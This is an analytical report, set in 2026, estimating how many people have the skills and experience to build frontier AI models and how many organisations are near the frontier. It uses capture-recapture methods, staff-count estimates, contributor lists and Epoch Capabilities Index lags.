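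Specialists in other parts of AI are another large group. Healthcare and bioinformatics, computer vision and software engineering are among the most common specialisms in the Zeki data, and in South Korea a fifth of the people specialise in hardware and connected devices. An excellent designer of camera chips may not know how to prepare text for pretraining. Even at the five conferences covered by *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, about 8 percent of the papers were theoretical and may not have required training a model.

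Universities publish many papers but build few leading models. Strauss and colleagues compared six American universities with five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) from January 2020 to March 2025. After dividing the credit for each paper among its authors, they attributed 3,578 generative AI papers to the universities and 1,527 to the companies. But Stanford HAI reports that, of the notable AI models Epoch AI identified in 2025, 87 came from industry and one from academia. A list of authors is therefore weighted towards universities, where people are least likely to have worked on a very large training run.

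### Employers that publish little

Publication records can also miss people who have the skills but don't publish. Element AI acknowledged in its report that its method might miss independent researchers and people in private labs and think tanks, according to TechHQ's *There's a global AI talent shortage, and a lack of diversity*. Engineers who keep large training runs going are also easy to miss, since their work may never lead to a paper with their names on it.

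This matters most at frontier developers. Strauss and colleagues credited OpenAI with the equivalent of 64 papers in just over five years, and Anthropic with 62. (A paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI.) These totals include research posts on the companies' websites. OpenAI had thousands of staff by 2025, so most can't have written many of those papers. The study had to collect Anthropic's work from its website because OpenAlex, a large public database of research, contained none of it, so a count based on OpenAlex alone would have shown no researchers at Anthropic.

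Companies also seem to have less reason to publish than they used to. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of industry-funded papers at top AI venues had declined by 14 percent since 2020, even though other researchers were engaging with them more. It concluded that large technology companies now depend less on leading conferences for attention. But industry-funded papers include work by university researchers with company grants, so this is only indirect evidence about what a frontier developer's own staff publish.

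Companies often withhold the work that would identify the people with the relevant experience. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), OpenAI and much of the industry have kept their training procedures secret since GPT-3 came out in 2020. Stanford HAI reports that 80 of 95 notable models from 2025 were released without their training code. If a company published its safety research freely but kept its pretraining methods secret, its author lists would include most of the safety team but almost nobody who prepared the data or ran the cluster.

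A change in publication policy can also look like a change in the workforce. If a hypothetical company has 1,000 researchers, and the number who publish each year falls from 400 to 100 after it tightens its publication rules, an annual count of authors will show a loss of 300 people although nobody has left. A count covering many years does better because it includes people who published before they joined. But it may still list them at their old university, and it misses programmers who went straight from a first degree to a secretive employer.

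These two errors bias the count in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. With enough work, researchers can remove the students and chip designers from a list, but to account for the people missing from it, they need some way to estimate how many there are.

### Estimating the people on neither list

Biologists also have to estimate populations they can't count in full. Jonas Klingwort, of the Dutch statistics office, gives an example in which somebody catches 50 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. A second catch of 40 fish includes 10 marked ones, or a quarter. The first 50 were therefore probably about a quarter of all the fish in the pond, which gives a total of about 200.

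The method is called capture-recapture, and it works with lists of people too. Suppose that one list has 4,000 people who have published on training language models, and another has 3,000 people whose public profiles describe such work. After somebody has carefully matched the names, 600 people turn out to be on both. The first list has therefore found 600 of the 3,000 people on the second, or 20 percent. If it has found 20 percent of everybody else as well, the total is

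4,000 × 3,000 ÷ 600 = 20,000.

The two lists together contain 6,400 people, so the estimate implies that another 13,600 are on neither. Chance would typically shift the estimate by only about 700, but matching errors can shift it more. If 150 of the 600 people on both lists appear under different versions of their names and nobody notices, the overlap falls to 450 and the estimate rises to nearly 27,000. Unqualified people on either list also distort the result, so they need to be removed first.

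*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that the calculation assumes each member of the population is equally likely to be on a list. In practice, it only requires that being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other, which is doubtful for AI researchers. The table gives two invented populations of 20,000 people each, half at universities and half at companies. In both, the lists have 4,000 and 3,000 names, as before.

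| Population | Where people work | On the author list | On the profile list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies discourage both papers and detailed profiles | Universities | 3,500 | 2,500 | 875 |
| | Companies | 500 | 500 | 25 |
| Companies restrict papers but allow profiles | Universities | 3,500 | 500 | 175 |
| | Companies | 500 | 2,500 | 125 |

In the first population, university researchers are likely to be on both lists and company staff are unlikely to be on either. Someone on one list is more likely to work at a university, and so more likely to be on the other list. The overlap is 900 people, and the formula gives about 13,300, a third too low. In the second population, the two lists mostly cover different people, so someone on one is less likely to be on the other. The overlap is only 300, and the formula gives 40,000, twice the true number.

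Secrecy therefore tends to make the estimate too high if an employer bans only papers, and too low if staff also leave their profiles nearly blank. The estimate leaves out anyone with no chance of being on either list, such as a government scientist doing classified work.

### What a third list adds

With only two lists, it is impossible to tell from the data which of these errors is present. A third list helps because it includes some people who are on neither of the first two. Suppose it has 1,500 names, of which 100 are on both earlier lists, 300 only on the first, 200 only on the second and 900 on neither. If the first two lists were unrelated, about 300 × 200 ÷ 100 = 600 of these people should be on neither. The actual number is 900, so the first two lists tend to include the same people, and 20,000 is probably too low.

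The same comparison can correct the estimate. Among people who are not on the third list, 500 are on both of the others, 3,100 only on the first and 2,200 only on the second. If the first two lists were unrelated, 3,100 × 2,200 ÷ 500 = 13,640 people would be on no list. Increasing this by half, to match the result within the third list, gives 20,460. Another 7,300 people are on at least one list, so the total is 27,760.

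This correction assumes that the first two lists are related in the same way among people on the third list as among people not on it. This assumption can fail, particularly if all three lists draw on researchers who like publicity. A good third list would cover staff at secretive companies.

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of the number of AI researchers. The closest uses of the method in the study of publications count documents. *About the size of Google Scholar* (2014) used the overlap between Google Scholar and Microsoft's academic search engine to estimate how many scholarly documents were on the web. In *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (2015), Loe and Jensen proposed using the method to decide when to stop searching for relevant papers. Documents are easier to match than people because their titles rarely change.

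In 2019, Element AI had two lists that could have been used to estimate the total, one of 22,400 conference authors and one of 36,524 self-described specialists, but its announcement doesn't say how many people were on both. Multiplying the list sizes and dividing by the overlap would give a total of about 82,000 if 10,000 people were on both lists, or about 205,000 if 4,000 were. Patents could supply a third list, because they name inventors even when the employer publishes no papers. Another could come from the contributor lists that some companies have released with individual models, which also identify people who worked directly on those models.

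## How many people have worked on frontier models, and how many does one effort need?

People with frontier experience are in one way easier to count than AI researchers in general, because they have all worked for one of a few employers. Those companies' headcounts include even people who have never published and have blank profiles. But headcounts also include salespeople, lawyers and engineers who have never worked on a training run, so using them to estimate how many people have frontier experience takes several guesses.

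### Staff counts

The most reliable count is Anthropic's. The company had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to its filing for a stock market listing, as reported in International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

OpenAI's number comes from press reports. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in March that the company had about 4,500 staff and planned to reach about 8,000. Palazzolo's July organisation chart, *OpenAI*, still gave roughly 4,500, which is odd for a company in the middle of such an expansion. The figure may have been old. In May, Palazzolo put Anthropic at around 3,000 people, although steady growth between the two dates in its filing would have taken it to about 3,700. Epoch AI warns that reported staff counts may be months old, so it estimates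 a company's current number by assuming that it has kept growing at its average rate over the previous six months.

Companies that sell workforce data can be much further off. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* gives 10,021 for June 2026, more than twice the press figure. Out-of-date press reports can't explain the whole gap, because Revelio also gives 2,811 for 2023, when The Information reported that OpenAI had grown from 375 people in February to 770. Revelio also classes OpenAI as a financial services company, which is another reason to doubt its figures.

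Schons and colleagues counted about 6,500 Google DeepMind staff on LinkedIn in 2025. Epoch AI cautions against comparing a division like this directly with OpenAI. Many OpenAI employees do support work that people elsewhere in Google would do for DeepMind, and some Google staff who work on AI may work outside the division. Comparisons with Meta have the same problem. The 3,000 people who listed xAI as their employer on LinkedIn may include many data labellers.

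### From headcount to experience

Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* cites figures from Anthropic's research institute showing that the technical share of the company's staff fell from 61 to 56 percent over a year, because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster than the technical teams. At 56 percent, about 3,000 of its 5,300 staff are technical. Many of them build products or keep the service running and have never worked on training models.

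No frontier developer seems to publish the share of its technical staff who have worked on training a frontier model. Here that work includes preparing data, pretraining, reinforcement learning, running the cluster and doing the evaluations that guide a run. A middle guess is 35 percent. One reason not to guess much higher is that many employees are new. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an investor's estimate that the median Anthropic employee has been there for roughly nine months. Growth at the rate in the filing would produce a median of about eight months even if nobody left, so the estimate isn't a sign of high turnover. But it does mean that about half the staff have had little time to work on a frontier model, unless they did so at a previous employer.

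Former staff add fewer people than one might expect. Someone who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic is already in Anthropic's headcount, so only people who have left every frontier developer need adding. Until recently, there were also few staff who could leave, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had only about 1,070 in late 2023. In Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese newspaper article that draws on CNN, the head of a firm that tracks private-company shares says very few people leave Anthropic. That could change with the company's November 2026 listing, after which the article puts the number of staff with shares worth over $1 million at about 5,100.

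Chinese developers are the hardest to include because their headcounts are poorly documented (Epoch AI has left Alibaba out of its company database for lack of data) and because the number that count as frontier developers depends on how close to the best a model must be. The low case assumes two developers with 150 relevant people each, the middle case five with 250 each, and the high case eight with 500 each.

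| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | 4,500 | 6,000 | 8,000 | Press count and hiring plan; middle is a guess |
| Anthropic staff | 5,300 | 5,300 | 5,300 | Company filing |
| Google DeepMind staff | 6,000 | 6,500 | 8,000 | LinkedIn count from 2025; low and high are guesses |
| Staff of Meta's AI laboratory | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | Guess |
| xAI staff | 1,200 | 2,000 | 3,000 | High is a LinkedIn count from 2025; the rest are guesses |
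| Technical share | 50% | 56% | 65% | Middle is Anthropic's share; using it for the others is a guess |
| Share of technical staff with training experience | 15% | 35% | 60% | Guess |
| Addition for former staff | 5% | 15% | 30% | Guess |
| People at Chinese developers | 300 | 1,250 | 4,000 | Guess |
| **Frontier-experienced group** | **1,800** | **6,400** | **18,000** | |

In the middle case, the five American developers have 22,800 staff. Multiplying by 0.56 and then by 0.35 leaves about 4,470 people with training experience. Adding former staff raises the total to 5,140, and adding the Chinese developers raises it to about 6,400.

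The low and high totals are too extreme, because they require every factor to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the range shrinks to roughly 3,000 to 12,000. But the errors may be somewhat related, because a company that calls more of its employees technical will probably have a smaller share of them working on training.

Better headcounts would not narrow the range much. With everything else at its middle value, varying the staff counts moves the total only between about 5,500 and 7,600, while varying the share of staff with training experience moves it between 3,500 and 10,100. An honest count from each company of the staff who have worked on training its main models would help more than any further work on LinkedIn.

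### Checking the estimate against contributor lists

Some developers name the people who worked on a model, which gives a partial check. But they use very different rules for who gets credit.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) names about 280 people, equal to about three-quarters of the 375 staff the company had the month before the report came out. The list is this long because OpenAI also credited people for legal work, communications and finance. The report groups people by what they did, so a reader can pick out the pretraining team.

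Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists core contributors, who worked on the project for at least two-thirds of its length, and other contributors, who worked on it for at least a fifth. It names more than 500 people, but would leave out an engineer who spent three weeks fixing the cluster and then returned to another team. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists about 200 names, and groups data annotators and business staff separately from the researchers and engineers. *Kimi K2* (2025), by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, lists more than 150.

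Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) lists about 3,300 authors, far more than the others. That is half of Google DeepMind's headcount on LinkedIn, though some authors may work in other parts of Google. The report on the first Gemini model had fewer than half as many. The number of people needed to train a model is unlikely to have more than doubled in about a year and a half, so Google probably credited more kinds of work.

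The middle case implies that about 1,300 people at Google DeepMind have training experience, and the high case about 3,100. If everyone on the Gemini 2.5 list had done technical work on training, even the high case would be slightly too low for Google. If two in five had, the middle case would be about right.

The five lists add up to roughly 4,400 names, though some people may appear twice because they changed employers. None of the lists covers Anthropic or xAI, and OpenAI's list dates from when the company had less than a tenth of its current staff. Only a very strict definition of who worked on these models would therefore give a total below 1,000.

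### What insiders say

People in the industry often give smaller numbers. A widely repeated claim that fewer than 1,000 people can build frontier models is usually credited to Naveen Rao, who led AI work at the data company Databricks. He didn't publish a method, and he had an interest in the number being low. Databricks had bought his start-up, MosaicML, largely for its ability to train models, and a team with that ability is worth more if few others exist. The number could still be right for a narrower group, such as people who could run an entire large training effort.

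In an August 2025 interview with CNBC, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described rivals' enormous pay offers as a bet that a "medium-sized handful of people" would find the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). He thought many more people could do this work. OpenAI could probably find many thousands of them, he said, and the world might have tens or hundreds of thousands.

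His larger numbers refer to people able to make such discoveries, whether or not anyone has hired them to try. They can't refer to people with frontier experience, since even the high case above gives only 18,000. The group he described is closer to the research-capable group, and perhaps wider, because it may include physicists and mathematicians who have never trained a model.

Altman also had reasons to prefer a large number. Meta was trying to hire his staff, and he had said that some of its offers included signing bonuses of $100 million. He also accused some companies of chasing "a few shiny names". A chief executive whose staff are being recruited would want employees to believe that he could replace them, and investors to believe that losing a few wouldn't matter. He could still be right, but he and Rao were both talking about the value of their own workforce, and neither showed how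 he got his number.

### How many people one effort needs

The size of the pool is a poor guide to how many people a single developer needs. In the middle case, the five American developers have an average of about 900 current staff with training experience. These staff work on several lines of models at once, try out ideas that mostly fail, and prepare the next generation while finishing the present one. A newcomer trying to match one good model could manage with fewer.

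Early teams were small. Anthropic had around 40 people in April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*, and 85 at the start of 2023, according to The Information. It released Claude that March. OpenAI had a few hundred staff when it released GPT-4 the same month, and fewer when it finished the main training some months earlier.

These examples have become less useful as models have become harder to build. Reinforcement learning on long computer tasks, for instance, needs people to create thousands of tasks and checkers, which was a minor part of the work in 2023. A more recent example is DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, which performed about as well as leading American models that didn't use extended reasoning. Its contributor list has about 150 names under research and engineering.

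In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025), of Stanford University and its Hoover Institution, identified 211 authors across five DeepSeek papers and traced the careers of 201. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had studied or worked at an American institution. Just 31 people had worked on all five papers.

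This is the best evidence that a team can get close to the frontier without hiring many people from the companies already there. Most of DeepSeek's staff could not have had frontier experience when they joined, at least not from an American developer. They were research-capable people who learned to do large runs by doing them, with the help of methods others had published. A count of people with frontier experience can therefore show how many could start a new effort at full speed, but it doesn't set a limit on how many efforts the world could staff in three or four years.

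Examples like DeepSeek are also a biased sample. Teams of 150 that spend two years on a model and fail rarely publish a technical report, so nobody knows how many such teams have existed. Having enough people is also not sufficient. In late 2023, The Information counted 275 staff at Cohere and 300 at Anthropic, but only Anthropic, which had raised more than $7 billion compared with Cohere's $435 million, went on to build frontier models.

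A reasonable guess for 2026 is that an effort to match a recent frontier model needs 150 to 500 technical staff, if it has the chips. In theory, 6,400 experienced people could fill 13 to 43 teams of that size. Most of them already have jobs they don't want to leave, but a new team could combine a few dozen veterans with able people who have never done a large training run.

### Leaders or the whole organisation?

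If a developer needs only a few hundred people and can train many of them itself, the hardest people to find might be the few who decide what to try. Employers act as if this were true. Ma reports that one offer to a researcher exceeded $1 billion, and that Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive to help lead Meta's work on superintelligence.

High pay is weaker evidence of scarcity than it looks, though. By late 2026 Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A researcher whose decisions made that spending 1 percent more productive would be worth almost $400 million a year. Slightly better judgment could therefore justify paying $100 million for the best available person, even if a thousand others were nearly as good.

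OpenAI's history gives evidence on both sides. All seven of Anthropic's founders left the company in 2020, as Palazzolo notes, and within about three years they had a competing model on the market. This suggests that a small group of leaders with enough money can rebuild the rest of an organisation quite quickly. But OpenAI kept producing frontier models after they left, and after the later departures of other senior technical and research leaders that Palazzolo mentions. An established developer still has its data pipelines, training code, records of failed experiments and people ready for promotion when its chief scientist leaves.

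So leaders are probably the scarcer input for a new effort, while an existing one depends more on the organisation as a whole. The number of research leaders depends mostly on which people and developers one counts. Assuming 15 leaders at each of eight developers gives 120, five at each of six gives 30, and 30 at each of twelve gives 360. All of these numbers are guesses.

### When AI does part of the work

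Headcount is a useful measure only if a person does roughly the same amount of work at different companies and in different years, and that is becoming less true. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude models wrote 90 percent of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. By August 2026, AI agents in Anthropic's research teams were working 19 hours for every hour a person worked, Financial Express reports. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

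These figures all measure activity, and it is hard to tell how much research that activity produces. Nobody thinks that Anthropic's engineers achieve 45 times as much as they did in 2024. The number of agent hours has the same weakness. If an agent's hour is worth 1 percent of a researcher's, 19 agent hours for each researcher hour add 19 percent to a team's output. At 5 percent they nearly double it, and at 20 percent they make a team of 100 equivalent to one of 480. Spending also can't keep doubling every month for long, since it would rise about 4,000-fold in a year.

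Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to research. In September 2026 it reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the share is uncertain, but the rise is large enough that it probably reflects a real change.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". It said the system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that people still set its research priorities. A person had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that took the system four to eight hours. This is OpenAI's own account, but the company has a product to promote and so has little reason to understate what the system can do.

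Hiring patterns also suggest that, for now, agents replace some of the work that junior staff used to do and make experienced staff more valuable. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent, according to Financial Express, and about a third of its machine learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Total technical hiring still kept growing.

If this continues, a new effort may need fewer engineers than DeepSeek did, so the lower end of the 150 to 500 range could soon be too high. It would need people with good judgment just as much as before, and they may become harder to find. Most people have joined the frontier-experienced group through junior jobs at frontier developers, and a company that stops offering those jobs will have fewer veterans in five years. Two developers with 1,000 researchers each may also differ greatly in what they can do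 if only one has access to the strongest agents and enough chips to run them.

### The counts side by side

The figures below cover different groups, places and years, so subtracting one from another would be meaningless.

| Group | Number of people | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in a list of AI-related occupations, United States | Nearly 28 million | 2026 | Older definition, applied by Rathinam and Kinoshita |
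| AI professionals, worldwide | More than 1.9 million | 2017 | LinkedIn data, reported by the NZ Herald |
| People with machine learning expertise, worldwide | 720,325 | Several years before 2025 | Diffbot's web search, reported by Xconomy |
| "Top AI authors and inventors", 21 countries without China | About 523,000 | 2025 | Zeki's career records, published by Stanford HAI |
| AI development workforce, United States | About 519,000 | March 2026 | Job adverts and employment data, Rathinam and Kinoshita |
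| People in AI, worldwide, including students | About 300,000 | 2017 | Mixed databases, Tencent Research Institute and BOSS Zhipin |
| Self-described AI specialists | 36,524 | Early 2019 | Online profile search, Element AI |
| Authors at 21 AI conferences | 22,400 | 2018 | Publication count, Element AI |
| Research-capable group, 403 consultancies only | 1,121 (252 to 3,165) | August 2025 | Classifiers applied to CVs, Schons and colleagues |
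| People capable of key discoveries | Many thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands | August 2025 | Altman's guess, reported by Ma |
| People able to build frontier models | Fewer than 1,000 | About 2025 | Guess credited to Rao |
| Frontier-experienced group, worldwide | 6,400 (1,800 to 18,000) | September 2026 | Staff counts multiplied by partly guessed shares |
| Research leaders, worldwide | 120 (30 to 360) | 2026 | Guess |

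## How many organisations have reached the frontier, and how far behind are the others?

Organisations are easier to count than people, because outsiders can test a model once its developer releases it. The counts below rely on released models, since funding rounds and hiring plans show only what a company hopes to do.

### Who has held the record

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many standard tests, or benchmarks, into a single score. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results and gives more weight to the more informative benchmarks. It scores only models with at least four results. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of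 task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

In Epoch AI's table of scores, which runs to mid-August 2026, GPT-4 took the lead in March 2023, and 17 later models each set a new record. OpenAI made 13 of these 18 models, Anthropic three and Google two. From GPT-4's release to 1 September 2026, OpenAI held the record about 80 percent of the time, Anthropic 16 percent and Google 3 percent. Google's two spells in the lead lasted 16 and 23 days.

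Some of these records were set by small margins. Claude Fable 5, the last model to set one, scored 162.5 in June 2026, against 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and the 90 percent interval around each score is about six points wide. Measurement error could therefore have hidden a fourth record-holder. The most likely candidate is xAI, whose Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and scored 0.6 points less than the best model at the time. If Grok 4 was actually better, xAI led for about four weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came within about a point of the record in July 2024. No Chinese model in the table got closer than 2.7 points to the record.

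The lead has changed hands since then, but only among the same three companies. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another score that combines several benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 Fable 5.2 still led a related index for comparing models over time, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

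OpenAI disputes that lead. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched Astra on 17 November, it claimed a score 5.5 percentage points above Fable 5.2's on a test of professional work. But Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9 to 51.4 percent on a test of business workflows but lost by 69.9 to 61.2 percent on a software test, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It is often unclear which of the three companies is ahead, but there is little sign of a fourth at their level.

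### Who is close behind

A model's lag can be measured at release or today. Lag at release is the time from when another organisation first reached the model's score to when the model came out. Lag today is the time from that same starting point to the present, so it keeps growing until the model's developer releases a better one.

The table gives both for each organisation's highest-scoring model, calculated from Epoch AI's scores. A zero means that the model set a record.

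| Organisation | Country | Best model | Released | ECI | Months behind at release | Months behind on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 157.1 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
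| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2026 | 156.4 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | China | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | United States | Inkling-Small | July 2026 | 150.2 | 9.2 | 10.8 |
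| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | 147.8 | 9.8 | 12.8 |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 143.1 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | 16.3 | 20.5 |
| Microsoft | United States | Phi-4 | December 2024 | 131.0 | 3.0 | 23.6 |

On 1 September 2026, two organisations were within three months of the frontier, five were within six months and ten were within twelve. Six of the ten were American and four were Chinese. The closest European developer, Mistral, was more than a year and a half behind. In Epoch AI's data, the highest-scoring model from outside the United States, China and Europe is Falcon-180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates released in 2023. It scores far below the original GPT-4.

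Raising the limit by just one month, from six to seven, would add xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, for a total of eight. Google, Alibaba and Moonshot were inside the six-month limit by only a few days, because OpenAI had matched the best scores of all three on 5 March. But Google soon released the Gemini 4 models, which led the Artificial Analysis index for a while, so a company's lag depends partly on when it last released a model. By contrast, Microsoft's Phi-4 was only three months behind when it came out, but nothing from Microsoft in the table has beaten it since.

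The same calculation for 1 September 2025 gives one organisation within three months of the frontier, five within six and ten within twelve. The six-month and twelve-month totals were the same a year later, but Moonshot had replaced xAI in the group of five, and Zhipu and Thinking Machines had replaced Mistral and Microsoft in the group of ten. The stable totals are partly luck, because Mistral, Microsoft and Meta only just made the twelve-month limit in 2025. Still, these figures show no sign of rapid growth in the number of organisations near the frontier, or of a collapse to two or three.

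### How precise the lags are

The lags in the table are less exact than their decimals suggest. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores 157.3, with a 90 percent interval from 154.7 to 159.7. A score at the bottom of that interval would put Moonshot 8.7 months behind on 1 September, and a score at the top would put it 4.3 months behind. These lags don't account for errors in the leading models' scores.

The estimated lag also depends on the index. Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to compare open-weight models with the earlier closed models that first matched them. He found that Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, whereas the ECI data give 33 days. Raschka's figure counts from the release of GPT-4o. On the ECI, Llama scored 0.17 points more than GPT-4o, a difference far too small to measure reliably, but enough to make the count start from the next record-holder's release.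 For DeepSeek-R1, Raschka's figure is 130 days and the ECI figure is 34.

These jumps happen because the record rises in steps. Dividing the gap in scores by the average rate of progress avoids them. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5, so this method gives a lag of 4.4 months rather than 5.9. If the rough conversion from the launch of the index still holds, a gap of five points also means Fable 5 could handle tasks about twice as long as Kimi K3 could.

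Missing models are a bigger problem for counting organisations. Epoch AI's table has no models from the Chinese companies ByteDance and Baidu, both of which build large models, so the count of ten within twelve months could be too low. Its only Amazon model is Nova Pro, from December 2024, which scored less than the original GPT-4 and would put Amazon more than three years behind. But Raschka found that Amazon's new Ergo model, whose weights came out on 1 December 2026, matched a score that Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. On that evidence, Amazon is now within six months of the frontier.

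As Raschka notes, the lag between released models may also differ from the lag between companies' best models, because a developer may have a stronger model that it hasn't released.

### Counting by training compute

A count based on training compute would not depend on benchmarks at all if developers published how much they used. Epoch AI looked for publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and had identified 33 by mid-2025. The names of the models point to 12 developers:

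| Developers | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 |
| Google | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI, Zhipu | 2 each |
| ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia, Saudi Aramco | 1 each |

To find them, Epoch AI reviewed all recent releases from seven companies known to have enough chips: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It looked more briefly at other known developers, and searched benchmark leaderboards and the most popular downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A language model became a candidate if it scored at least as well as the weakest model known to have passed the threshold. Epoch AI accepted slightly lower scores for Chinese models to catch borderline cases. It found another 22 models that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

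Deciding which candidates had used 10²⁵ FLOP was harder. When a developer has disclosed the number of parameters and the amount of training data, training compute is easy to calculate. Epoch AI calls nine of its 33 estimates high-precision, but none of the nine is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. For several of those companies' models, it had to estimate compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute was known.

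Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would have put it on the wrong side of the threshold. The method also fails for reasoning models, which improve their answers by using more compute after training, so the list includes OpenAI's o1 and o3 as "speculative" entries, along with eight other models. GPT-4.1 is included because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by the time GPT-4.1 came out.

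For the leading companies, the compute test relies largely on benchmark results, plus some knowledge of their chips, so it can't provide much independent support for the ECI ranking.

Even with perfect data, 10²⁵ FLOP would be a poor definition of the frontier. Saudi Aramco and Inflection passed it, but neither has a model in the ECI table. DeepSeek is not among the 12 developers, although DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, slightly more than Grok 3 at 139.1. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3, so if R1 was below the threshold, Grok 3 took at least 46 times as much compute to reach about the same score.

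### The projection for 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected in May 2025 that about 10 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026. It first estimated the size of the largest training run from trends in investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumed that the training compute of other models would be spread out below that maximum in roughly the pattern seen since 2010. It counts models built from the same original training run, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, as one.

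The mid-2025 list contains only two models above that level, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4. The estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is speculative, and its plausible range starts at half the threshold. Nobody appears to have published a later count that would test the projection, and the leading developers disclose too little for outsiders to make a good one. Ten is plausible, since five companies with two large runs each would reach it, but that figure isn't based on a count of actual models.

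The past trend leaves the number of models at the start of 2027 very uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is around 30, but its conservative scenario gives about 10 and its aggressive one about 80. The scenarios differ partly in how many models each year use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest. The historical median is three a year. Epoch AI's median scenario has 11 such models in 2030, and its aggressive one has 56. The cutoff for this measure rises with the compute of the largest model, but the measure still counts models rather than organisations.

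### How far behind are open-weight models?

Several of the organisations close behind the leaders, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, let anyone download their models. Several groups have measured how far these open-weight models trail closed ones, and they usually find a gap of about four months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the gap at 4.4 months using METR's data on task length, and that Epoch AI estimated it at four. Mozilla supports open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy, but the table above also shows a 4.4-month lag for Kimi K3 at release.

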